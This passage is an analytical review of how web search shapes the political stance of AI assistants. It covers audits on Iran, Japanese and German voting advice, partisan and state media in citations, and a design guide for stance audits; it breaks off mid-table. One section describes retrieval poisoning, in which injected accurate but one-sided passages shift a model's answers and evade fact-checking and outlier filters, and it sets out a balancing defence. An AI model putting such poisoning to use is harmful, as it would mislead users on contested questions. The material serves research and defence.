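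The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both with native search and with Exa as a fixed index. It tested two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, only with Exa. Each of the 48 prompts ran twice on each of these 12 combinations of model and search, which gave 1,152 answers, all from a single day.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers blind to which model had written them. It gave 1 to answers that agreed with the Iranian government's account, 2 to balanced answers and 3 to answers that challenged it. A refusal would have scored 0, but no model refused. Subtracting 2 therefore converts the scores to a stance scale from -1 to +1.

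| | Native search (5 models) | Exa (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the models' average scores | 2.42 to 2.61 | 2.42 to 2.50 |
| Gap between opposition and government vocabulary | 0.67 to 1.08 | up to about 1.5 |
| Citations of outlets funded by foreign governments | 7% to 10% | 31% to 33% |
| Overlap in cited sites between two runs of a prompt | 13% to 31% | 78% to 88% |

When the models searched with Exa, their seven averages fell within about 0.08 of one another. With native search, the spread was about 0.20. Claude (2.61) and Grok (2.58) were the most critical of the government, and Gemini (2.42) was the least. Gazzetta concludes that much of what it had called the models' character came from the search layer.

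The averages support this, but the differences between them are small. Each average covers 96 answers, so a difference of 0.20 equals about 19 answers moving by one point, and a difference of 0.08 equals about eight. Between 4% and 21% of prompts received a different score on their second run, so the differences on Exa may only be variation between runs.

The models' sources changed far more than their stance. With native search, two-thirds of GPT's citations were to international bodies, campaign groups and academic work, while Claude relied most on exile media and Grok on English Wikipedia. With Exa, BBC Persian was the most-cited source across the models. Claude's average stance score only fell from 2.61 to 2.50. Most of these sources are probably critical of the Iranian government, so replacing one with another rarely changes which side an answer takes. An index dominated by Iranian state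 media might have had a much larger effect, but Gazzetta didn't test one.

All the scores depend on one judge, which belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.50 on Exa, at the top of a very narrow range, so there is no clear sign that the judge favored it. An error that affects every model is a more serious risk. For example, if the judge mistook an answer's use of government vocabulary for agreement, it would exaggerate the effect of loaded wording across all the models. Gazzetta had nobody available to check a sample by hand.

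### Loaded wording with each kind of search

Gazzetta measured the effect of loaded wording by subtracting the average score for prompts in government vocabulary ("Tell me how Iran's enemies exploited…") from the average for prompts in opposition vocabulary ("Tell me why the case galvanized millions…"). The largest possible gap is 2 points.

With native search, the gap ranged from 0.67 for Claude to 1.08 for Kimi. With Exa, it grew for every model except GPT and reached about 1.5 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Only 88 of the 1,152 answers agreed outright with the government, but 63 of those came from prompts in government vocabulary. Each average in this comparison seems to cover only about a dozen answers per model, so small differences between models are unreliable. The gaps are still several times as large as any difference between the models' overall averages.

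Gazzetta's explanation is that Exa matches keywords, so a prompt in government vocabulary retrieves pages that use the same vocabulary, and the model's answer follows those pages. This is plausible, although OpenRouter says Exa matches both keywords and meaning.

The difference may also depend on who wrote the query. In OpenRouter's older search tool, the Exa search runs before the model starts, so the model can't write its own query and the user's words presumably shape the search directly. Gazzetta doesn't name the tool it used, but the error it describes for missing native search matches the older tool's. If so, the models in the Exa half couldn't replace loaded words with neutral ones, as a model that writes its own queries can, and part of the larger gap would come from that. The high overlap between runs on Exa also fits this explanation, because identical queries tend to return identical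 pages.

### Similar averages, different reactions

It may seem odd that the models' averages converged on Exa while their reactions to loaded wording still differed. The reason is that only two of the six kinds of Persian prompt use leading vocabulary, and those two push the score in opposite directions. Here are two invented models:

| Kind of prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.5 | 2.5 |
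| About the future | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Government vocabulary | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Opposition vocabulary | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Checking a government claim | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Checking an opposition claim | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.47 | 2.42 |
| Gap between vocabularies | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The averages differ by 0.05, which is within the range that Gazzetta found on Exa. But someone who asked in government vocabulary would get a fairly balanced answer from A, while about half of B's answers would agree with the government.

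Gazzetta reports that the gap varied threefold between models on Exa. If the largest gap was about 1.5, the smallest would be about 0.5, probably for GPT, because every other model's gap had grown from at least 0.67. All seven models used the same engine, and if the user's words determined the search, they also received much the same pages. The threefold difference would then come mostly from how each model handles a loaded question and the pages the search returns. A shared search engine can therefore remove most of the difference in average stance between models but still leave a large difference when users phrase their questions in one side's terms.

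### When no search ran

When given native search, Gemini used it for only 21% of the Persian prompts and 54% of the English ones, about 28 of its 96 answers in total. Kimi used it for 84 of 96, but its interface didn't return page URLs, so Gazzetta couldn't analyse its sources.

Gemini therefore produced most of its native results without searching, and part of the spread between the five models comes from whether they searched. Gazzetta treats this as a feature of the infrastructure. But the model usually determines whether a search runs, so Gemini's tendency not to search in Persian could just as well be a trait of the model itself.

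Gemini's results also provide a rough test of how search changes the effect of loaded wording. Its gap was at most 1.08 when it mostly answered without searching and about 1.5 when it received pages from Exa. In the health experiments by Amirshahi and colleagues, question wording had less effect once the model had a document to read, but the document was the same for every wording. When the wording also affects which documents are retrieved, search can make the wording matter more.

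### Voting advice in Japan

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the week before Japan's Lower House election on 8 February 2026. The researchers asked each system which of 11 parties an imaginary voter should support, and told it to search the web and name exactly one. Each prompt gave the voter's gender, region and type of area. All prompts except those in a comparison group also gave the voter a left- or right-leaning view on one of 12 policies.

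The study used 36,300 synthetic profiles, but only 1,100 were distinct. Each system received the full set once a day for up to seven days. The recommendations depended heavily on a profile's policy view and hardly at all on gender or location. The table shows how many percentage points each left-leaning view added to the Japanese Communist Party's share of recommendations, compared with profiles that gave no view.

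| The voter wants to | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web-only Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 33.8 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | 54.4 | 65.8 | 37.3 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| Move away from nuclear power | 74.6 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 90.5 | 66.9 |
| Keep all the seats in parliament | 16.6 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 61.9 |
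| Allow spouses separate surnames | 9.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 0.9 | -6.9 | 5.5 | -1.3 | 0.0 |

Across all 12 policies, the increase averaged 29 points for GPT-4o Mini, 48 for Gemini, 53 for GPT-5 Mini and about 60 for each version of Grok. But left-leaning views on foreign workers and the consumption tax hardly helped the Communists anywhere, and GPT-5 Mini recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party to most voters who wanted more foreign workers.

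When given no policy view, the systems showed no general preference for the left. Three of the five recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of answers, and none recommended the Communists in more than 7.3%. The Communists won 4.40% of the proportional vote in the election, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP halves number of seats in February 8 general election* (2026).

Miyazaki and Hall argue that simple policy matching can't explain these recommendations, because other parties held the same positions. On nuclear power, for instance, the Social Democrats, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Tax Cut Coalition gave the same questionnaire answer as the Communists. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall adds that a system that only matched voters to parties would spread its recommendations among them.

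That last step doesn't follow, because a system that may name only one party could rate the Communists a slightly better match than the Social Democrats and name them every time. That choice might even be reasonable on some issues. For example, the Communist Party refuses corporate donations, so it is a natural first choice for someone who wants to ban them. The requirement to pick one party probably made a modest preference look much stronger, but it doesn't explain why systems from three companies had the same preference.

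### Open party pages and closed newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall trace that shared preference to the pages the systems could read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on an open website, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI crawlers. They argue that the systems read a lot of party material, treat it as journalism and recommend the party. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, states as fact that the sources the models can access drive the results.

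Some of the citation data support this account. The Communist Party's website was the second most cited site for both GPT-5 Mini and the web-only version of Grok. Party websites were the main type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in 12.9%.

Grok's citations don't fit well with the explanation that a lack of newspaper sources caused the pattern. Newspapers, mostly the business daily *Nikkei*, were the main source in 48.0% of the web-only version's answers, far more than for GPT-5 Mini, so Grok should have shown less of the pattern. Yet Grok recommended the Communists more often in response to left-leaning views. Gemini included links in only 0.1% of its answers, so its sources are unknown.

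Miyazaki and Hall rely on the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), which calls robots.txt "an extremely effective aid" for refusing unauthorized use. They didn't measure which newspapers blocked which crawlers. An assistant may still see a newspaper's articles even if its robots.txt file asks crawlers to stay away. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a lawsuit in which *Nikkei* and another large daily, the *Asahi*, allege that an AI company ignored their robots.txt files and kept using their articles.

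The publishers also say they cannot keep Google's AI search from using their articles, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026). If they are right, blocking can't easily explain why Gemini recommended the Communists.

Miyazaki and Hall tested whether models confuse party material with journalism by giving four models 30 web addresses to label as news media or public relations. The list contained seven newspapers, six broadcasters, 11 party news pages and six decoys, such as a university and a pop group. Each model labelled the list 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. The models nearly always recognized newspapers and broadcasters. Their labels for party pages varied, and searching didn't reliably improve them.

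Neither label is clearly wrong for *Akahata*, which looks like a newspaper and belongs to a party, as Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge. The test had no label for a partisan newspaper, so a model that calls it "news media" may still be able to identify its owner. The test also can't show that the label affects the advice. To show that, the researchers would have had to change how they presented *Akahata*, or remove it from the search results, and see whether the recommendations changed.

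### Adding posts from X

The two versions of Grok used the same underlying model, but one searched only the web and the other also searched X. Adding X reduced the Communists' share of all recommendations by 1.0 percentage point and the Liberal Democrats' by 1.4. The left-wing Reiwa gained 1.9 points, the largest increase for any party. Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest shift to the left, contrary to the common American expectation that X leans right.

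The overall shift is small, partly because larger shifts on individual issues cancelled out. With X search, the increase in Communist recommendations fell from 90.5 to 66.9 points for opponents of nuclear power, but rose from 28.2 to 45.9 points for supporters of separate surnames. As in the Iran audit, comparing only averages would miss most of the search layer's effect. The comparison doesn't identify which X posts were responsible for these changes.

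### Switching search off

If the pages found in a search cause the Communist recommendations, switching search off should remove them. Miyazaki and Hall tested this after the election, on 17 March 2026, by running four more powerful models with and without search. The table shows how many points a left-leaning view added to the Communists' share.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
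| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Switching search off made almost no difference for three of the four models. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of 100 requests without search, so its result is uninformative. Each figure covers only 48 left-leaning requests, so a four-point change is about two answers, and the comparison group had only four requests. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect of search, but the results are strong evidence that the three models didn't need search to produce the pattern.

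The older models gave mixed results in a larger test on 11 March, with 1,100 requests per model in each condition. GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the Communists as much without search as with it, or slightly more. In GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect of left-leaning views remained without search but was much weaker. GPT-5 Mini also relied most on party websites, so open party pages may be part of the explanation for that model, but they can't be the main explanation for the others.

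Miyazaki and Hall draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In the summary, they attribute the pattern to the open party site and the blocked newspapers. In the appendix on the test without search, they write that the pattern seems to reflect "a structural feature of these models" rather than the availability of web search. The second conclusion fits the test better.

### Training as the rival explanation

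The obvious alternative explanation is what the models learned in training. The models with disclosed training cutoffs had learned nothing about the 2026 campaign, yet without search they still linked left-leaning views to the Communists. The party dates from 1922 and Reiwa from 2019, so much more text connects the Communists with opposition to constitutional change. A model could learn that connection from newspapers, encyclopedias or the party's opponents, even if its training data included nothing from *Akahata*.

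Newspapers that block crawlers could still affect models indirectly, because many of those crawlers collect text for training. If newspapers block them and party websites don't, a later model could learn more about a party from the party itself. This explanation fits GPT-4o Mini poorly, because its training data ends in October 2023, only two months after OpenAI announced its training crawler, so publishers had had little time to block it. Paywalls may have kept many articles out of the training data long before then.

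There is better evidence that blocking changes which outlets an assistant cites, though the effect depends on the product. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, tested four AI tools on questions about the news. Its report *Revealed* says the BBC was missing from the answers of ChatGPT and Gemini, partly because of unclear rules about the use of its content. But Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, notes that Perplexity cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocked its crawlers.

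Blocks can also affect live answers more directly than the figures for training crawlers suggest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user's request calls for them, and that 16.9% blocked requests from two of Anthropic's crawlers, which is harder to ignore than a line in robots.txt. None of these studies tested whether losing an outlet changed the stance of the answers. If a similar outlet takes its place, the stance may stay the same.

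A German study offers a comparison in which retrieval seems to have played no part. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 real voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They describe no search step. They compared Gemini's advice with a formula that picks the party closest to the voter. For voter positions *x*, party positions *z* and importance weights *w* on the three issues,

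match = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|)

A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement on important issues lowers the score most. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. Most of its other choices were in the same political camp as the formula's, but it favoured particular parties within each camp. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, about one and a half times as many as the formula did. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula.

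Gemini's choices in Germany resemble the Japanese results, in which the models also settled on one party among several similar ones. The party that benefited was on the far right in Germany and on the far left in Japan, which counts against a general preference for the far left. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, but they didn't measure this. They also note that Gemini may place the parties differently on the issues than the experts behind the formula did. An earlier study they cite found the opposite error in an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, which overestimated support for Die Linke when it predicted how Germans had voted in 2017.

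## Deliberate attempts to change what models retrieve

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a model that reads the web, without access to the model or the company that runs it. People who read the model's answer may never see the page that influenced it. Retrieval is therefore a security problem as well as a source of accidental bias.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, which added five malicious texts per question to a collection of millions of documents. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 97% of cases. The result shows that the size of a collection offers little protection, because a model reads only the few documents that best match the question and an attacker has to compete only with those. The web is a harder target, since a page has to be indexed and rank well before a model can read it.

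Some attempts to change what models find are ordinary. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, Dustin Lloyd, who found that chatbots had little information about him. He openly published questions and answers under his own name on his campaign website, and the chatbots then began to connect his personal history with his policies.

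In other, more troubling attempts, people plant falsehoods, publish large amounts of accurate material that argues only one side, or hide who runs a website. They can do all three on the same site. A fact-checker can catch a falsehood, but catching accurate, one-sided material means counting how many pages argue for each side, and exposing a hidden owner means tracing who registered or paid for the site.

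### Accurate documents that argue one side

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested how far accurate documents can shift a model's stance. They used 210 contested questions on 42 topics and a fixed collection of about 52,000 documents. A model wrote short passages, each arguing one side of a topic, from material on ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments in public debates. The researchers then added to the collection either favourable passages on every topic or critical passages on every topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 passages and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 252 to be one-sided and supported by their sources.

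If a topic already has *N* ProCon documents and the researchers add *n*, the injected share is

share = *n* / (*N* + *n*)

For each question, a search program gave the model the five best-matching documents. A judge model scored the answer as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or -1 (against), and the researchers averaged the scores. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, the only model they tested at every share.

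| Passages added per topic | Average injected share | Stance score, favourable passages | Stance score, critical passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | -0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | -0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | -0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | -0.325 |

Without any added passages, the score was +0.043. Four other models, tested only at the highest share, also moved in the direction of the passages. Their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with favourable passages and from -0.095 to -0.424 with critical ones. Critical passages moved Google's Gemma much less than the others.

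The 18.9% is a share of the ProCon documents on each topic. The added passages made up about 0.6% of the whole collection, but they filled 28% to 35% of the places among the five documents that Claude read. The search program ranked them highly, perhaps because each was a short, direct argument about the topic.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on an ordinary assistant. As in some earlier experiments, the models had to rely only on the supplied documents. They also had to answer in three to five sentences and couldn't refuse. An ordinary assistant can search again or describe both sides at length. The researchers also put the passages directly into the collection, which a campaigner on the web can't do.

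### Why fact-checking misses it

Accurate articles can still favor one side, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in dozens of true articles about late, over-budget reactors. An answer based on them could cite a genuine source for every sentence, so it would pass the usual tests of whether a model's answer follows from its documents.

Other common defences look for documents that seem out of place. Yang and colleagues describe one that groups documents by meaning and discards those outside the main groups, and another that favours documents closely connected to many others. These wouldn't help much against accurate articles about delayed reactors, which would fit in with everything else on nuclear power. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much either, because no two of the 588 passages in the experiment were near-copies.

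### Balancing what the model reads

Yang and colleagues' own defence leaves the planted documents in place but controls the mix that reaches the model. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. The software then picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If it can't fill a category, it looks as far down as 50th place. An added instruction tells the model that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

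They measured the benefit as the reduction in distance from zero:

reduction = |score without the defence| − |score with the defence|

For Claude, the reduction ranged from 0.106 to 0.350 across the four shares and two directions. The two smallest reductions, both at the 6.4% share, could be due to chance. At the highest share, Yang and colleagues also tested each part of the defence separately.

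| Defence at the 18.9% share | Stance score, favourable passages | Stance score, critical passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from balancing the documents. An instruction alone had little effect, perhaps because it can't supply arguments that are missing from the documents. In earlier experiments, instructions had also done little to change models' preferences for particular outlets.

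The balanced set still contained about one planted passage on average. Another method, which chose documents that differed in content, included slightly fewer critical passages (0.90 per question against 0.99) but left a larger lean (-0.148 against +0.038). Five documents can make different arguments for the same side, so varied content does not guarantee a balanced stance.

The defence adds little computing time. On a graphics processor, labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer. When nobody had planted anything, the defence also raised a judge model's average rating of how well the answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with little change in accuracy.

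However, the defence depends on the classifier, which mislabelled about one in ten of the planted passages, mostly by confusing support with opposition. On a question about electronic voting machines, two passages supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook the attacks for opposition to the machines. The model received four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of planted passages rose from three to four.

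The defence also relies on the assumption that both sides deserve equal space. That is defensible for the 210 questions, which came from a public list of controversial issues. But on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, applying the same rule would mean searching as far as the 50th-ranked document for two that claim they do, and a fringe view could make up 40% of what the model reads. Even on open questions, the rule is based on the number of documents and not their quality, so it may replace a careful report with a poor one from the other side.

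### Partisan sites that look like local news

Partisan groups were running websites that imitated local newspapers before ChatGPT existed. American journalists call these sites "pink slime". The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, began studying them in 2019 and describes one network, Metric Media, with more than 1,200 sites.

In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit of how often chatbots cite pink slime sites. Its analysts wrote questions based on recent election coverage by 12 of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. The chatbots cited at least one pink slime site in 48.2% of answers, and in 7.7% such a site was the only source cited in the text. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation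 to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts' Politico Magazine article at length.

ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2%). With only 24 answers per chatbot, smaller differences, such as the two-answer gap between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%), mean little.

NewsGuard built its questions from the partisan sites' own stories, and there may have been few other pages to find on some of them, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. The audit is better evidence of what chatbots do when a partisan page closely matches the question, which is what the owners of such sites hope to achieve.

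The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that the gap may exist because the left-leaning sites post far more often, which gives the chatbots more material to cite.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. As Novaknown points out, it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also supplies data used as guardrails in AI models. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but its choice of questions made a high figure likely. The word "misinformation" in Slashdot's headline overstates the audit's findings, since the audit counted partisan sources, not false statements.

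Readers often can't tell who owns a site from its name. Novaknown describes two sites covering Alaska's Senate race, the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, traced the first to American Independent Media and the second to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The Alaska Independent's web address was less than four months old when NewsGuard published its audit.

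*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR, describes ten supposed local news sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belonged to a group of 37 sites identified by the security firm VisionHeight. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

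NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, Huo reports, so products with access to the same web can handle such pages differently. The report doesn't establish whether Google's search engine, its models or some other filter made the difference.

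One person can build a site that chatbots cite often. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, an election site that Ben Torres Ezrick built alone using AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests. An audit done a few weeks before an election can therefore miss a source that chatbots cite often by polling day.

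AI has also made it cheaper to publish in bulk. *Synthetic Sources?* used detection software to check the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The software classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. These pages are not necessarily false or slanted, and many probably exist only to attract visitors.

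### State media in citations

Governments have more money than most campaigners and can keep publishing for years. In Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that spreads false claims across the web to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. In another NewsGuard test, reported in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established publications for the originals.

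In late 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on foreign policy, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each one with "Cite your sources". State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers (Siskind 2026, *AI-Amplified Narratives*), which is the highest published figure for state media.

This figure depends heavily on how FDD classified one outlet. FDD's own experts labelled the sources and counted Qatar's Al Jazeera as state-aligned, but not the BBC. The models cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so the total would probably be far lower without it. Siskind lists its government funding and its ties to Qatar's ruling family among her reasons for including it. She also describes the material as propaganda that serves America's adversaries, although two of the top sources she names, Al Jazeera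 and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, come from US allies.

The results for Russian outlets don't depend on that choice. The models cited Pravda or the news agency TASS in response to 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, although Google's first 100 results for the same question included no Pravda pages. This is only one example, but it suggests that a user's exposure to such sites depends partly on the search engine.

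Loaded questions can increase that exposure. At an event recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a speaker described a test in which chatbots cited more Russian state media as the questions became more biased. The count left out pro-Russian influencers on X, whom Grok also cited.

Siskind attributes the prominence of state media to free access. State outlets publish a lot for free, while many Western newspapers use paywalls or block AI crawlers. This explanation is more plausible than Miyazaki and Hall's similar one for the Japanese voting advice, because it is about citations, which depend directly on what a crawler can reach. However, FDD didn't test it by comparing similar outlets with and without paywalls.

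FDD argues from its findings that AI companies should rank state-controlled media lower and that the US government should require transparency about citations when it buys AI systems. Ranking these outlets lower would give whoever drew up the list of outlets influence over the answers. It could also remove useful evidence, since a question about the Chinese government's position is hard to answer well without Chinese state sources.

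### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot can cite state media without endorsing its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, four search engines and the AI summaries that three of those engines show above their results.

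On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the false premise about the monastery. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines' ordinary results did, while the AI summaries left them unchallenged more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

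NPR judged the search engines leniently. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even though users might never have opened it. The chatbots still did better, but NPR was lenient with them too in this comparison, counting answers as failures only if they didn't challenge the story at all. Meta AI, for instance, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

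The chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, but they handled these sources better. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT said the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This answer would be a failure in an audit that counted only citations.

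NewsGuard supplied the false stories and the fact-checks for this test. The favourable result is more convincing because NewsGuard sells protection against unreliable sources and so has little to gain from showing that chatbots cope well. Google objected to the method, saying that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

It is hard to say whether chatbots have improved. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, but it tested different products and stories from the 2026 test. The 2026 test also used only English questions. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

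Fact-checkers had already examined all 15 stories, but a new falsehood may circulate for days before anyone publishes a rebuttal. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Aslett and colleagues found a similar pattern when people searched the web.

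The test is also a poor measure of how chatbots handle accurate but one-sided material. A chatbot can reject the claim that Ukraine bombed the monastery because it is false, but it has no such reason to reject a true article about a reactor's cost. A model could do very well in NPR's test and still shift its stance as much as the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment did.

### From a citation to a changed answer

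None of these audits tested whether a partisan or state-linked page changed the stance of the answer that cited it. ChatGPT might have put McCann first even without the Kalamazoo Beacon, since his own campaign website could have supplied the same plan. Copilot might have taken only polling dates from the Ballot Brief.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Siskind writes that the answers were often more balanced than the sources they cited, and argues that this hides the problem because people who follow the links will find more extreme material. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the stories may have had few reliable sources, which would explain both the citations and the errors.

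The strongest evidence of a change in stance is still the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which planted passages made up about a third of what the model read. In NewsGuard's audit, most answers that cited a pink slime site also cited other sources in the text, and one partisan page among several may have little effect on an answer's stance. The 13 answers that relied on a pink slime site alone would be the best place to start looking for an effect.

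## How to design a stance audit for models that search

Many studies of AI search measure a finished answer or a list of sources, so the researchers have to guess which stage produced it. An auditor can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the same questions under several conditions, called arms, that each change one stage.

### Deciding what to test

The auditor first has to decide whether to test the model, the search layer or the product that people use. Suppose a newspaper finds that an assistant's answers favour new nuclear power stations. The developer needs to know whether to retrain the model or replace the search service, so it needs tests that change one at a time. An election regulator may not care which is responsible, because voters see the combined result. The regulator should test the product with ordinary accounts and default settings.

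These tests can give different verdicts that are all correct. For example, a model with no lean of its own may use a search engine that returns mostly favourable pages, so the model passes and the product fails. OpenAI's decision to leave search out of its bias evaluation makes sense for testing a model, but a good score is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves with search switched on. An auditor can also test the wrong thing by accident, as Gazzetta did when a developer service silently substituted one search engine for another.

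### The arms and what they separate

A full audit has six arms.

| Arm | Who writes the queries | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | nobody | nothing |
| Native search | the model | results from the provider's own service |
| Fixed index | the model | results from one engine that every model has to use |
| Fixed queries | the auditor | results for those queries, from either engine |
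| Shuffled order | the auditor | one set of results, in a new random order each time |
| Supplied documents | nobody | the full text of that same set of pages |

One arm on its own says little about causes. The useful information is in the differences between arms.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Native search and closed-book | everything that search adds |
| Native search and fixed index | the search layer |
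| The model's queries and the auditor's, on one engine | query writing |
| Two orders of the same results | ranking |
| Shuffled order and supplied documents | the choice of which pages to open |
| Two models with the same supplied documents | how each model weighs evidence |

The comparison between shuffled order and supplied documents is the easiest to get wrong. When Xiao and Yu gave models the full text of every relevant document, they also reshuffled all but the first, so more than one thing changed. An auditor should use the same orders in both conditions and allow enough tool calls that the model could open every page.

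A model with a search tool may not use it, so comparing native search with closed-book runs estimates the effect of offering search, not of using it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, compares models with and without search, but few of its trials included a search under the default instructions. Suppose that offering search moves a model's average stance by 0.05 and that the model searches in 25% of its runs. If the tool has no effect on the other runs, the average shift in the runs with a search is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. Comparing runs with a search to runs without one would be misleading, because the model chooses when to search and may do so on questions where its stance is already unusual.

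All the arms should run at the same time, with their requests mixed together. In one follow-up to *OWE-Bench*, the runs without search took place two days after the runs with search, and a provider can change a lot in that time.

### A worked example

To find out whether a lean comes from the model's queries or from the search layer, an auditor needs to test four combinations of the two. In this invented example, one model answers a set of questions about nuclear power, and a positive score means its answers favour nuclear power.

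| | Native search | Fixed index | Effect of the search layer |
|---|---|---|---|
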